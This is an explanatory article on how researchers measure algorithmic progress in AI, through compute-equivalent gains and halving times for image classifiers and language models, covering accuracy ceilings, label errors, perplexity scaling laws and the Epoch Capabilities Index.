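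Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that better software libraries helped the newer classifiers in their data, while re-implementations gave old and new networks the same benefit. But faster software does not change how many operations a network performs, so it could affect the result only for classifiers whose compute they had to estimate from hardware and training time.

A more likely reason is that the formula extrapolates badly to small budgets. It implies that a classifier in 2022 could reach 60% accuracy with 0.000015 times AlexNet's compute, or about 7 × 10¹² FLOP. With this budget, EfficientNet-b0 could train on only about 6,000 of the 1.28 million images, once each, so the prediction seems very unlikely to be right. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

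The formula explains why Hernandez and Brown saw so little difference between their two targets. At ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy of about 0.76, it gives a halving time of 7.1 months, only 7% shorter than at 0.60. Comparing only these two levels would not have revealed even the strong ceiling effect in the table.

### Ceilings in later scaling studies

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula assumes that a classifier with unlimited compute and data would be 100% accurate. Other researchers have fitted a lower limit. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters and described their error rate as

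E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

C is compute, d accounts for the images that even a trivial classifier gets right, and c is the error that remains however much compute is available. The error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes for more than two orders of magnitude of compute, then began to flatten. In a test with ten labelled examples per class, one network's error rate levelled off at 27% after training on 30 million images but reached 19% with larger datasets, so some of the apparent ceiling on accuracy is due to a shortage of data.

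*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of curve to compare two ways of learning from captioned images. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions. With little compute, CLIP is more accurate, so MaMMUT's compute-equivalent gain is below 1. MaMMUT becomes more accurate somewhere between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

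The fitted minimum error on ImageNet is 0.111 for CLIP and 0.076 for MaMMUT. From these curves, MaMMUT's compute-equivalent gain is:

- about 2 at 80% accuracy;
- about 9 at 85%;
- about 600 at 88%;
- infinite at 89%, because CLIP never gets there.

The networks in the study scored at most about 80%, so all the larger gains are extrapolations. These extrapolations are also sensitive to the training schedule. When Nezhurina and colleagues used a simpler schedule, the fitted minimum error was 0.121 for CLIP and 0.198 for MaMMUT, which reverses the order of their accuracy ceilings. MaMMUT's ceiling becomes 80.2%, slightly below the 80.3% that a large MaMMUT network reached with the usual schedule.

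Leaving out the minimum error makes the curves less accurate at predicting the performance of larger networks. The largest MaMMUT network in the test reached an accuracy of 79.4%. A curve with a minimum error predicted 79.7%, and one without it predicted 82.5%. The measurements show that the curve bends, but they aren't enough to determine the minimum error.

### Label errors as a second ceiling

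Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would not score 100%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

If the label errors were random, scores much above 88% would be nearly impossible. But Zhai and colleagues' largest network scored 90.45%, so it must have matched some of the wrong labels.

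EVA-02, a very accurate recent classifier, often matches labels that are wrong. Among images with at least one valid class, Volkov and colleagues judged 4,150 original labels wrong. EVA-02 matched about 43,940 original labels but gave valid answers for only about 42,570 of the images whose original label was right. So it matched at least 1,370 wrong labels, a third of the 4,150. Presumably the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, and the network learned them.

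Label errors do not set a hard limit on accuracy, but they change what the top of the scale measures, because a classifier can gain points there by imitating the people who labelled the images. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, their largest network beat an earlier one by 1.9 points on the original labels (90.45% against 88.55%) but by 0.09 points on ReaL, an older set of corrected labels.

Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) examined the 1,892 validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. According to new labels from Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these images were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier correctly identified anything. A classifier would therefore gain the last few points of accuracy mostly by matching wrong labels.

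Top image classifiers still make some real errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake a few of them made on a corrected subset of ImageNet, where the best scored over 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

The choice of labels also affects comparisons between kinds of algorithms. With the new labels, general-purpose models that handle both text and images gain 5 to 6 points, while EVA-02 gains only 0.05. GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by 18.8 points on the original labels and by 13.7 on the new ones. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 10.8 points for general-purpose models in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes.

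### Remedies

One remedy is to replace accuracy with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 100%. A rise from 90 to 95% then counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55%. Another is to plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale, so that every halving of the error covers the same distance.

Neither remedy changes a fixed-performance saving. Two classifiers with the same accuracy also have the same log-odds and error rate, so each curve reaches the threshold at the same compute as before, and the halving times in the table stay the same. The fixed-compute gain does change, and shares of credit based on it can change too, although Erdil and Besiroglu's Shapley shares barely changed when they switched to log-odds.

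The scale matters more for extrapolation, which is easiest when the curve is straight. Using either log-odds or raw error rates assumes a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling is lower, the curve still flattens unless the minimum error is subtracted first. Raising CLIP's accuracy from 80 to 85% cuts its total error by a quarter but cuts the part above the fitted minimum of 0.111 by more than half. Given the exponent of CLIP's curve, this improvement takes 3.6 times the compute if the minimum is ignored and 38 times if it is subtracted. An error of a few points in the minimum would therefore change the estimate a lot, and the two training schedules of Nezhurina and colleagues gave MaMMUT minimums that differ by 12 points.

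Mid-range thresholds avoid most of this. Between 0.60 and 0.80, the halving time in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula varies only from 7.7 to 6.7 months, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. But estimates at these thresholds measure how much less compute an existing ability needs and leave out abilities that were previously out of reach. Hernandez and Brown think new abilities are probably the larger part of progress. An infinite multiplier is a poor way to include them because it cannot be averaged with anything. It is more informative to give the reduction in compute at a mid-range threshold and report separately how far the ceiling has risen, and whether better algorithms or more data raised it.

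Dropping the most accurate classifiers from a regression can bias the estimated effects of both time and compute, because it selects classifiers by their scores and removes many of the newest and largest ones. It is safer to keep them in the fit and avoid estimating a multiplier near the ceiling. Researchers can also remove the mislabelled images or use the corrected labels, provided they can still test the old classifiers.

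Switching to a harder benchmark may not help, since many harder benchmarks consist of images that earlier classifiers got wrong. Guo estimates that in one of these, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

Reports on AI progress still use both older estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44-fold saving and the 16-month halving time, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses nine months for computer vision. Over ten years, the compute needed falls about 180-fold if it halves every 16 months and about 10,000-fold if it halves every nine months.

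## Language models: perplexity and gains that depend on scale

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a loss of 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20, so on average it predicts as well as a model that always narrows the next token to 20 equally likely options.

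Even an ideal model could not predict text perfectly, because writers choose between words that fit equally well. The irreducible loss is what would remain with unlimited compute and data. Estimates for large collections of web text run from about 1.7 to 2.0. The rest of the loss follows a scaling law: it falls as a power of compute, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a straight line on a log-log plot. For small Transformers trained on web text, Gundlach and colleagues fitted

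L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where C is training compute in FLOP. With a curve like this, anyone can convert perplexity into compute, but the exchange rate varies. By this formula, cutting perplexity by 10% takes:

- 1.5 times the compute from a perplexity of 100;
- 3 times from a perplexity of 20;
- 26 times from a perplexity of 10.

The last two figures extrapolate far beyond the networks used in the fit. They show that the irreducible loss has the same effect as the accuracy ceiling in image classification.

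Perplexities can be compared only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the perplexity per token rises even if the model is just as good.

### One scaling law for 231 models

Ho and colleagues used published results, much as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the perplexity, publication date, model size and amount of training data. The test texts were two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers have used for decades.

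Their starting point is a scaling law from 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after the model its developers trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the values a network adjusts during training), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it gets more data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

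To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially over time, even if the actual model and dataset stay the same size. The doubling time follows from four coefficients:

1. The parameter term shrinks by 0.004 per year on a log scale, and its exponent α is 0.068. Effective parameters therefore grow at a rate of 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06 per year.
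2. The data term shrinks by 0.036 per year, and its exponent β is 0.040. Effective data grows at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 per year.
3. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to 0.96 per year for effective compute.
4. The doubling time is ln 2/0.96, or 0.72 years, which is 8.7 months.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data and report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This differs slightly from 8.7 months because of rounded coefficients and the resampling.

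Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. When one is higher in a resample, the other tends to be lower, so their combined effect is estimated much more precisely than either one. These coefficients therefore don't establish that nearly all the progress was in the use of data.

The estimate relies on small differences in loss. By the coefficients above, doubling compute and allocating it optimally lowers the loss by only 1.7%, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by 2.4%. Minor changes in how researchers test their models could therefore be mistaken for algorithmic progress. For example, newer models often use more of the preceding text to make predictions, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this is 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Tokenizers seem to matter less, since a version of the formula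 that accounts for vocabulary size gives a doubling time of 8.0 months.

Ho and colleagues' best-known figure is an extrapolation. They write that from 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They compare this with roughly million-fold growth in actual compute, and in a separate Shapley calculation they attribute 5 to 40% of the improvement to algorithms. The 22,000 figure is higher than their main estimate implies. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, the gain over nine years is only about 7,400-fold. A 22,000-fold gain requires halving every 7.5 months. They based their chart of these gains on the ten best versions of their formula, whose median halving time of 7.8 months gives about 15,000.

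Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold compute saving, and Ho and colleagues found no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. To observe one, someone would have had to train a 2014 design with thousands of times more compute than a recent model of equal quality. Ho and colleagues also warn that the extrapolation does not account for scale. Recent techniques may bring little or no benefit to very small models, so the estimate is not evidence that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a large one.

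### Three targets, three halving times

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method, similar to Hernandez and Brown's. They chose a well-known model, looked for later models with about the same perplexity, and calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach that perplexity had fallen.

| Model that sets the target | Range of loss | Halving time (months) | Saving over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
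| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 | 9× |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 | 280× |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 | 120× |

The last column compounds each halving time over four years. The fastest rate is 2.5 times the slowest, and over that period it produces a compute saving 30 times as large as the slowest rate does.

Ho and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reference performance. But the ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so the targets are almost the same. If the halving time depended only on the level of performance, the halving times for these two should be the closest of the three, but they are the furthest apart. Few later models have both a known compute budget and the right perplexity, and the choice of those few probably explains much of the difference. For this reason among others, Ho and colleagues preferred the formula, which uses all their models.

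### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3, or a perplexity of about 200.

| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
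|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block of the network | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedule | below 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together, they measured a 1.33-fold gain for the modern version, while the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold gain. An old component can perform badly because it does not suit the newer parts around it, and an ablation includes the effect of this mismatch in the measured gain.

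However, the size of the discrepancy depends on the method. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many network sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

The largest comparison was with the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can directly use any earlier token in its window. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this gain by other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

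### Curves with different slopes

The missing factor could come from improvements that help more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They used the same web text and tokenizer for all models and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. Then they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget.

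The Transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The older Transformer, with the four reverted components, had an exponent of 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues consider close enough to 0.093 to treat the later components as a constant multiplier. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also hardly changed the exponent.

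With different slopes, the compute-equivalent gain has no single value. Setting the two fitted losses equal gives

gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

where C is the Transformer's compute and 39.7 is the LSTM's coefficient, the counterpart of the Transformer's 86.2. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be a constant. Here the power is about 0.39, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold.

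Naming a compute budget still does not settle the answer, because the budget could belong to either design. One calculation gives the Transformer the budget and asks how much more the LSTM would need to match it. The other gives the LSTM the budget and asks how much less the Transformer would need. The published fits lead to these results:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the Transformer has this budget | Gain if the LSTM has this budget |
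|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 | 49 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 | 360 |

With parallel curves, the two columns would be identical. At the budget in the last row, which Gundlach and colleagues use for a typical notable model of 2023, they differ tenfold. The exponents behind the table are rounded to three decimals, and rounding alone could move the figure of 3,600 by a factor of two. (The paper's own extrapolation implies about 1,700 for the same comparison.)

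The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under the Chinchilla law, parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues treat the Chinchilla law as correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following the older rule. By their formula, the gain from switching is a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. It falls to 1.0 at 10¹⁹, where the two rules agree, then rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 46 at 10²⁵.

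The last figure applies to a mistake that developers probably never made at that scale. For their own estimate, Ho and colleagues stopped at PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, because developers of later models such as GPT-4 probably knew the better rule. They estimated a gain of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at PaLM's.

Gundlach and colleagues combined everything at the 2023 budget:

- Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, still trained by Kaplan's rule, is worth a factor of 352.
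- Switching to the Chinchilla rule is worth 3.7.
- All the improvements with constant gains, including mixture-of-experts, are worth 2.6 together.

The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a log scale, and the Transformer alone for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions give a gain of only about 20-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a 20-fold gain means the compute needed halved every 31 months, and a 3,360-fold gain means it halved every 11 months. Moore's law, which has a doubling time of two years, falls between these rates, so hardware would seem to have improved faster than algorithms to someone with a small compute budget, but more slowly to someone at the frontier.

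### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformers in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes grow quickly over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Varying the assumed irreducible loss within a plausible range changed the gain much less.

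The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because researchers spent years working out how best to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate and checked that one layer worked better than two. Researchers have little reason to look for a better way to scale LSTMs, but finding one could narrow the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers and errors in the exponents could account for the difference. But their estimate starts in 2012, while Ho and colleagues counted from 2014. Over the full eleven years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 54,000, so the real discrepancy is closer to 16-fold. Some of it may come from the regression. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correlations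 between the scale of models and their measured efficiency could have inflated Ho and colleagues' estimate by about a factor of ten.

The two studies disagree most about the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 77 at 2017 budgets, and 352 at 2023 budgets even with the older scaling rule. Other estimates are closer to those of Gundlach and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched an older translation model with 61 times less compute.

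The form of Ho and colleagues' equation explains much of the disagreement. It assumes that a Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimate at 4.6%, and that every design has the same exponents. The gain is therefore nearly the same at every scale, 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the Transformer's advantage actually grows with compute, that growth would most likely appear in the equation's yearly trend, because compute budgets also grew over time. Gundlach and colleagues accordingly suggest that compute, more than time, drove much of the measured progress.

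The historical data cannot settle whether the exponents changed. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula with changing exponents, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose.

### Progress relative to what

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts whose design never changes, but each year's model uses more compute, in line with the historical growth of 4.1 times per year. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because that gain is always twofold. The growth relative to the LSTM comes from the added compute, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

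One remedy might be to compare each new algorithm with its immediate predecessor, at the compute budget of the time, and multiply the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already measure their progress every few months, in which case scale dependence would distort their estimates only slightly. Multiplying successive gains would have counted the switch to the Transformer once, at its 2017 value of about 77, and added nothing more for it as budgets grew. The product is a sensible measure of how inventive researchers were, but it does not equal the compute that an LSTM would need to match a current model.

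Perplexity also makes it hard to measure improvements in training data. A model does better on test text that resembles its training text, so changing the training data can lower perplexity without making the model more useful. Patel and Han avoided perplexity for this reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained models with every combination of yearly recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth 12 times the compute, and better models were worth 3.7 times.

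Multiplying the two gives a total of about 44, or a halving time of 13 months. Multiplying is reasonable here because Patel and Han found that data and model improvements were mostly independent. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. If so, the gain from data would shrink with scale, whereas the gain from the Transformer grows.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

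Until late 2026, outside researchers had to estimate progress from published models and small experiments. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's own models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and use it to inform shared safety standards. The data cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured the losses on part of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

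According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under a power law, steady growth in effective compute should lower the loss by less each year. Taken at face value, the series therefore means that effective compute began to grow faster.

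Converting the fall into compute requires the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. If the exponent were 0.093, as for the small Transformers above, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take:

- 7 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0;
- 42 times if it is 0.4;
- 1,200 times if it is 0.6.

The true exponent for OpenAI's models on code may be quite different, which adds to the uncertainty. The factor also combines compute and algorithms, because the loss alone cannot separate them.

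The break also has a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research in one model in March 2026. Larger training runs followed over the next few months. On this account, research continued at an ordinary pace, but the loss fell unusually slowly before the break and unusually fast after it. The early part of the series fits this explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

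Fitting one straight line to a stalled period and another to a catch-up period would exaggerate any lasting acceleration. A few more years of data would help to distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration, since a catch-up ends when the backlog is used up.

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which would raise the loss per token from GPT-4o onwards. If OpenAI didn't correct for it, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the switch.

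### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarizes them as follows:

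- Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results.
- Developers can change the number through the way they train the model or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Two drawbacks of using loss affect estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement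 learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137.

Perplexity may also miss changes in the other direction. The sharp break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in two indices of overall capability. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR researchers tentatively attribute this to differences in how well models use many output tokens. Perplexity scores one prediction at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it solves a hard problem.

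A compute-equivalent gain based on perplexity therefore covers only part of recent algorithmic progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the omitted part for reasoning models with public parameters. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of public-parameter reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity measured on code, web text or a mixture. Some of this improvement probably came from additional compute in later training and at run time rather than from better algorithms. An estimate that holds perplexity fixed would still show no progress among these models.

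## Language models on many benchmarks: one capability scale from many tests

Perplexity doesn't measure most of what a model learns after pretraining, so researchers also track progress with benchmarks. But a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard mathematics test, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy test of everyday reasoning. Developers also move on to new tests every year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

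### How 38 tests share a scale

The data are 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function from the image-classifier formula. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. No model has to take every test. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects them.

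The slope determines how sharply a test separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public version of the scale, compares two equally difficult tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

A test loses influence once models have mastered it. By the formula, raising a model's index from 145 to 155 lifts its ARC-AGI score from 48% to 88%, but raising it from 175 to 185 adds less than 0.2 percentage points. A score near 100% therefore fits a wide range of capabilities, and harder tests are needed to narrow that range.

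Like Elo, the scale has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 about 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

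Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model to fit the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The model assumes that scores vary less near 0 and 100%, so tests that models have mastered keep more influence than before. It cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the results. On ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% by itself implies a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% implies 22.

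### From capability to compute

The paper assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and that better algorithms shift this line without changing its slope:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The calculation has four steps:

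1. Estimate k from models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, give an average of 0.168. Each doubling of compute therefore adds about 0.116 units of capability.
2. Calculate b for every model with a compute estimate by subtracting k ln F from its capability.
3. Measure how fast b rises among the most capable models of their time. The result is 0.297 units per year.
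4. Convert the rise into compute. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

At this rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 4.7 months. The conversion works like the one for Elo, but uses 0.116 units per doubling instead of rating points per doubling. The arbitrary units cancel out because stretching the scale multiplies k and the rise in b by the same factor.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The paper also gives results for each generation separately.

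| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly compute-equivalent gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

A lower k raises the estimate because compute then explains less of the growth in capability, leaving more to algorithms, and because each unit of capability corresponds to more compute. The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 figure as suspect but identifies no good reason to exclude it.

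Using more models still leaves the yearly gain uncertain. A line through all models with known compute has a slope of 0.22, which lowers the estimated yearly gain to between 2.7 and 3.5. This slope is probably too steep, because fitting on compute alone attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, as it does in chess. A regression on both compute and release date gives a yearly gain of 20 (95% interval 7 to 40), but compute grew over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

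The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. The figure of 6 comes from the models with the highest capability. Tracking those with the highest b, which get the most out of their compute, raises it to 9.

### Matching models directly

The paper's appendix also estimates the yearly reduction in compute without using k. For each band of capability 0.3 units wide, it selects the first model and every later model that used less compute than all earlier ones in the band. A line through these models gives the reduction. Ten bands give reductions by factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400 per year, with a median of 10.

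The bands overlap, so the ten estimates are not independent. The two largest come from the bands 1.2–1.5 and 1.3–1.6, which share two-thirds of their range. The bands are also 0.3 units wide, which with k at 0.168 corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute, as much as a year of progress by the main estimate. A model near the bottom of a band can therefore seem far more efficient than one near the top without any improvement in algorithms.

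Extrapolating from short intervals is another problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million.

The appendix also measures the fixed-compute gain by comparing models that used similar amounts of compute at different times. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units per year, with a median of 0.4. At the same k, 0.4 units correspond to a factor of about 11, which is close to the median of the direct comparisons, although individual results vary too much to be useful.

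### What the scale solves and what it assumes

The joint scale largely removes the ceiling of any single test and allows tests to change over time. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and dropping random sets of benchmarks hardly changes this rate. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the scores about as well as the logistic curve.

The choice of period affects the rate more. A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, objected to leaving out models from before 2023. Including earlier models, for which the paper has few scores, lowers the rate to 0.42 units per year.

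The scale also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. The paper finds that Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Such differences affect estimates of algorithmic progress if some skills improve faster than others at the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores attainable with each amount of pretraining compute on six benchmarks. Limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of the six, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. A scale with many mathematics tests will therefore show faster algorithmic progress than one with few, and the scale's developers think their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

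The size of a unit on the capability index is also an assumption. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling choices determine the distance between scores. A different curve could stretch the top of the scale more than the bottom, which would bend the line relating capability to log compute and change the main estimate. Direct matching mostly avoids this problem because two models with equal capability stay equal however the scale is stretched.

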